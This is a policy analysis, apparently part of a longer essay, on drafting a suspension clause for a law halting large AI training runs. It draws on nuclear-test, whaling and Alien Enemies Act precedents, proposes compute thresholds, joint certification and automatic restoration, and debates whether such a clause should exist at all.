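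Ordering an official to certify breaches doesn't guarantee that the official will do it. Under American law, the secretary of commerce was to certify countries whose fishing would "diminish the effectiveness" of an international conservation programme, and Congress later made sanctions automatic after certification. But in *Japan Whaling Assn. v. American Cetacean Soc* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this wording did not oblige the secretary to certify every breach of the whaling limits, so he could still avoid sanctions by not certifying. In not certifying Japan, he had relied on its promise to stop commercial whaling, according to ELR's *American Cetacean Soc'y v. Smart* (1987). A duty to certify any training run above a stated size would leave an official less discretion than a duty to certify "threatening" AI progress.

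Certification may be easy for an official who wants to go ahead. Before the United States tested an anti-satellite weapon against an object in space, President Reagan had to certify that it was negotiating in good faith on limits and that the test was necessary to avert "clear and irrevocable harm" to national security (Los Angeles Times, 1985). He sent Congress the certification on 20 August 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985), but the Pentagon delayed the test because its lawyers found that the 15-day waiting period had not ended (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Anyone could count the days, so the waiting period was easier to enforce than the requirement of good faith, which was largely a matter of opinion.

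Courts would probably do little to check the finding itself. In Dalton v. Specter (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges cannot review a decision that a statute commits to the President's discretion. The closest recent case involves the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets the President remove citizens of a hostile nation during a declared war, an "invasion" or a "predatory incursion". In March 2025 President Trump invoked it against a Venezuelan gang that he claimed Venezuela's government was directing.

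In *W.M.M. v. Trump*, Judge Leslie Southwick (2025) wrote for an appeals panel that judges must accept the President's findings about what had happened and who was behind it. But the President had to state those findings, and the judges would decide whether they amounted to an invasion or incursion. The panel held that they did not. Law professor Steve Vladeck notes that the administration's own intelligence agencies had rejected the factual basis for the proclamation, so even a panel that ruled against the President would have accepted facts that his own experts disputed.

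The ruling is no longer a precedent. The full appeals court vacated it four weeks later and dismissed the appeal as moot in August 2026, after the government removed the three named petitioners under ordinary immigration law. But if other judges followed the panel's reasoning, precise definitions would matter a great deal. A court could do little with a declaration that a rival was "racing ahead", but it could reject one that omitted a fact the statute required, such as the size of the training run. A challenger would also need a right to sue, and a citizen who merely feared AI would probably lack the concrete injury that federal courts require.

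A President might also look for a way around the clause. According to a government plan cited by the Congressional Research Service, the President could declare a national emergency and waive the legal restrictions that would slow preparations for a nuclear test. A halt law could rule out such waivers, but a President might still claim some other power.

British law would allow the one-chamber veto that American law forbids. Parliament often lets ministers change the law by order. Some orders need the approval of both Houses, while others stand unless either House annuls them, usually within forty days. But the government normally controls the House of Commons, which last annulled an order in 1979. The House of Lords is more independent but rarely insists on a rejection. In 1968 it rejected an order imposing UN sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, then approved a nearly identical one a month later.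 So the minister who declared a defection under a British halt law would usually belong to the party that controlled the vote on it.

### A declarer with a disputed right or a bad record

Foreign governments could not stop a suspension under domestic law by denying that the person declaring it had standing, as they did at the Security Council in 2020. A domestic challenge would more likely concern whether the person who signed the declaration lawfully held the office. A President could leave the inspectorate without a director to prevent a finding, or install a temporary one to get the finding he wanted. The law could avoid both problems by naming a career deputy to act as director whenever the post is vacant.

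The case where the government itself has broken the halt is harder. Iran accused the E3 of breaking the nuclear deal, and no institution could rule on the accusation. Under an AI halt law, the inspectorate could rule on such accusations. If it found that the government had carried out or knowingly allowed a forbidden run, the government could not certify a rival's defection until it had stopped and disclosed that run. Without the word "knowingly", a single rogue company could prevent the country from responding to a rival. The nuclear test law has no rule like this, so drafters would have no model to follow.

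### Which countries and how much training

The nuclear test law refers to a test that "a foreign state conducts". But companies train most AI models, so an AI clause should cover training by anyone under a foreign state's jurisdiction.

The clause should probably not cover every foreign state, however. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They concluded that a halt has to cover every country, but their estimates also suggest that a country years behind poses little immediate threat of overtaking anyone. The clause could therefore name the states that might soon take the lead, much as the House named the former Soviet republics in 1992, and require the inspectorate to revise the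 list every year.

The law can set one limit for domestic training runs and a different one for the foreign runs that would lift the halt. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also uses two thresholds, and would require monitoring of training above 10²² operations, well below the level it bans. A suspension clause could ban American runs above 10²⁵ operations but respond only to foreign runs above 10²⁶. If analysts overestimated a foreign run of 10²⁵ operations by a factor of three, they would still not mistake it for a defection. Runs above 10²⁶ would also be easier to detect than smaller ones. But a rival could train at up to ten times the American limit without lifting the halt.

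Companies and governments will look for gaps in the wording. In December 1985 Congress banned anti-satellite tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union kept its own moratorium. Peace Magazine reported that the Pentagon then planned to aim the weapon at the heat of a star instead. An AI developer could similarly split one training run into several smaller ones, so the law should count all the computation that goes into a model, including later fine-tuning. The nuclear testing bill shows the precision required. Its definition covers any explosive test that exceeds critical mass and releases "any nuclear energy".

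### Evidence, waiting and silence

American courts sometimes require "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". This standard is a reasonable match for the 79 per cent certainty needed under Gan's illustrative payoffs. The law could also require at least two independent kinds of evidence, such as satellite images and an informer's account.

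Much of this evidence would be secret. The nuclear testing bill would require the President to notify Congress in a public document, with a classified annex if necessary. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a public report and a classified one before each nuclear test. Under the bill, members of Congress could compare the public claims with the secret evidence before voting. If a suspension needed no vote, someone else would have to make that comparison. A small panel of judges could read the annex, including any dissenting views from the intelligence agencies, while a security-cleared lawyer argued that the rival was innocent. The panel would announce whether the secret evidence supported the public statement. British courts already use security-cleared lawyers in closed hearings, although not to defend foreign governments.

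The precedents for a waiting period range from none in the 1992 test law to 180 days in the bill that would replace it. Thirty days, as in the Iran snapback, seems a sensible compromise for AI. The rival could use the month to answer the accusation or admit inspectors, and either certifier could withdraw its certification. If one did, no laboratory would have restarted, so other countries would have no resumption to declare under their own suspension clauses. However, a rival with a three-month training run could finish a third of it while the United States waited.

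The halt should continue if either certifier refuses or stays silent. If both certify, the limit should rise on the thirtieth day without another vote, because the accused country's sympathisers in Congress could stop the process by delaying a vote.

### How much to lift and how to restore it

The law could reduce the damage from a false alarm by raising the computing limit instead of ending the halt, as the naval powers did with the limit on battleship size in 1938. The computing limit might rise tenfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations.

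The limit should then return automatically after a fixed period unless both officials certify again. Whoever wants the suspension to continue would have to justify it. The 1992 law has no way to restore the ban, and a President who liked being free of it would be unlikely to ask for one.

Automatically restoring the halt would not fully undo the suspension, because companies would keep what they had learned and could keep the models they had trained. The law could forbid companies to release or further train models above the old limit once the halt returned. It should also make them stop any training run still in progress. Otherwise a company could start a very long run on the last day of the suspension and continue it after the halt returned.

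### Two illustrative clauses

Both of the following are illustrations, with none of the definitions that a real law would need. Illustration A adapts the nuclear test law:

> No one in the United States may conduct an AI training run of more than 10²⁵ operations after 1 January 2028. This prohibition ends if and when someone under the jurisdiction of a foreign state conducts such a run after that date.

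Illustration B uses joint certification:

> (1) The President and the Director of the AI Inspectorate may each certify to Congress, on clear and convincing evidence, that a listed state has conducted or allowed a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations since the halt began. If both do so, the limit rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations 30 days after the second certificate. (2) The limit does not rise if either withdraws their certificate within those 30 days. (3) The limit returns to 10²⁵ operations 180 days after it rises, unless both certify again that the state is still conducting or allowing such runs. (4) Each certificate must publicly state the size, place and approximate date of the run. A classified annex may contain the supporting evidence.

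The parts of Illustration B have different amounts of support:

| Part | Basis |
|---|---|
| Two officials must agree | Partly precedent: the 2025 nuclear bill proposes a joint finding, but about American warheads |
| Only listed states count | Precedent: the 1992 House amendment named the former Soviet republics |
| Foreign trigger ten times the domestic limit | Inference from how hard small runs are to measure and find |
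| Clear and convincing evidence | Inference from the likely costs of each kind of error |
| Public statement with a classified annex | Proposed in the 2025 nuclear bill |
| 30 days, with a right to withdraw | Precedent: the Iran snapback |
| A higher limit instead of no limit | Precedent: the 1936 naval treaty |
| Automatic return after 180 days | Inference from the lack of any such rule in the 1992 test law |

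### Four cases

| Case | Illustration A | Illustration B |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, chip records and an engineer reveal that a listed rival hid a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations | The whole ban ends | The limit rises tenfold after 30 days |
| One intelligence agency reports such a run and the others disagree | Nobody has the job of deciding | The halt stays unless both officials are convinced |
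| A company in a small, unlisted state trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations | The whole ban ends | The halt stays |
| A government that wants to resume accuses a rival on weak evidence | The ban probably ends in practice | The halt stays if the director refuses to certify |

If clear evidence of a large hidden run emerged, Illustration A would treat the American ban as having ended on the day the run passed 10²⁵ operations, perhaps months before anybody knew. An American company that began its own secret run after that day would turn out to have broken no law. Illustration B avoids this problem but may seem weak. The rival would have a model trained with twice the computation of anything American companies could lawfully build, and those companies would have to wait a month before starting. If the rival then stopped, the American limit would return after 180 days even though the rival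 still had its model. Congress could pass a new law if it thought this response inadequate.

Illustration A works worst when the report is disputed. Each company's lawyers could decide that the ban was over. A prosecutor might then have to show that no forbidden run had taken place abroad, using intelligence agencies would be reluctant to reveal in court. Under Illustration B, the limit would probably stay in place. That is the right result unless the agency is right, in which case the rival gains time while officials look for better evidence.

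Under Illustration A, the small state's run would end the American ban, just as India's 1998 test ended the nuclear ban, whether or not it threatened anyone's lead. An American company could deliberately end the ban by renting about 8,000 older chips abroad for three months. Under Illustration B, the run would not end the ban, because the state is not on the list and the run is too small. But a listed rival might secretly pay for a larger project in an unlisted state, so a full version of the clause should also cover runs that a listed state finances or directs.

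A government determined to resume could easily get around Illustration A. The President could announce that a foreign run had ended the ban and tell prosecutors to bring no cases. Under Illustration B he would also need the director's signature, but he might dismiss a director who refused. Constitutional law limits how far Congress can protect such an official from dismissal. Congress can't appoint its own auditor instead, because the Supreme Court held in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Still, Illustration B would require two officials to sign specific public claims and repeat them after 180 days, and colleagues who knew the claims were false could contradict them. This might stop a hesitant government, but probably not a determined one with a loyal majority in Congress.

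### Whether to have a suspension clause at all

The main argument against any suspension clause is that a rival's breach doesn't make it safer for a country to resume its own AI development. If advanced AI could kill everyone, a second project only adds to the danger. Under Gan's payoffs, staying halted is also the better choice once a race is risky enough. On this view, the country should keep its own laboratories closed and use sanctions or other pressure to stop the rival.

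A suspension clause can also weaken a halt before anyone defects. Companies that expect a suspension have a reason to keep chips, staff and plans ready, and rivals may take those preparations as a sign that the halt will not last. The clause could also let a hostile government that preferred a race end the American halt at any time by carrying out one large training run.

Supporters reply that no legislature would pass an unconditional halt. The sponsors of the nuclear test law made a concession to the White House, which gives this claim some support, and Guthrie's objection about China suggests that AI legislation would face the same pressure. The Sanders and Casar bill, which apparently has no suspension clause, is too recent to be much of a test.

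The supporters are probably right about the politics, but a halt without a suspension clause would not really be unconditional. Congress could repeal it after a rival's breach, and quickly if enough members wanted to. Without the clause, the House, the Senate and the President would decide after learning what the rival had done. A clause matters most when it lets the executive lift a halt that Congress would have kept, which is also when a false or self-serving declaration would do the most harm.

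Congress could compromise by promising only a vote. If the President and the director both certified a defection, each chamber would have to vote within 30 days on whether to raise the limit, and the halt would continue if either chamber voted no. Wavering legislators would have an answer to the question about China, but the threat would deter a rival less, because the rival might bet that Congress would hesitate.

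The choice of version depends mostly on how dangerous a race would be. Legislators who think it would probably end in catastrophe should offer no more than the guaranteed vote. Those who fear falling behind more than a race have a reasonable case for Illustration B. Illustration A would make sense only if foreign training runs were as easy to detect as India's nuclear tests.
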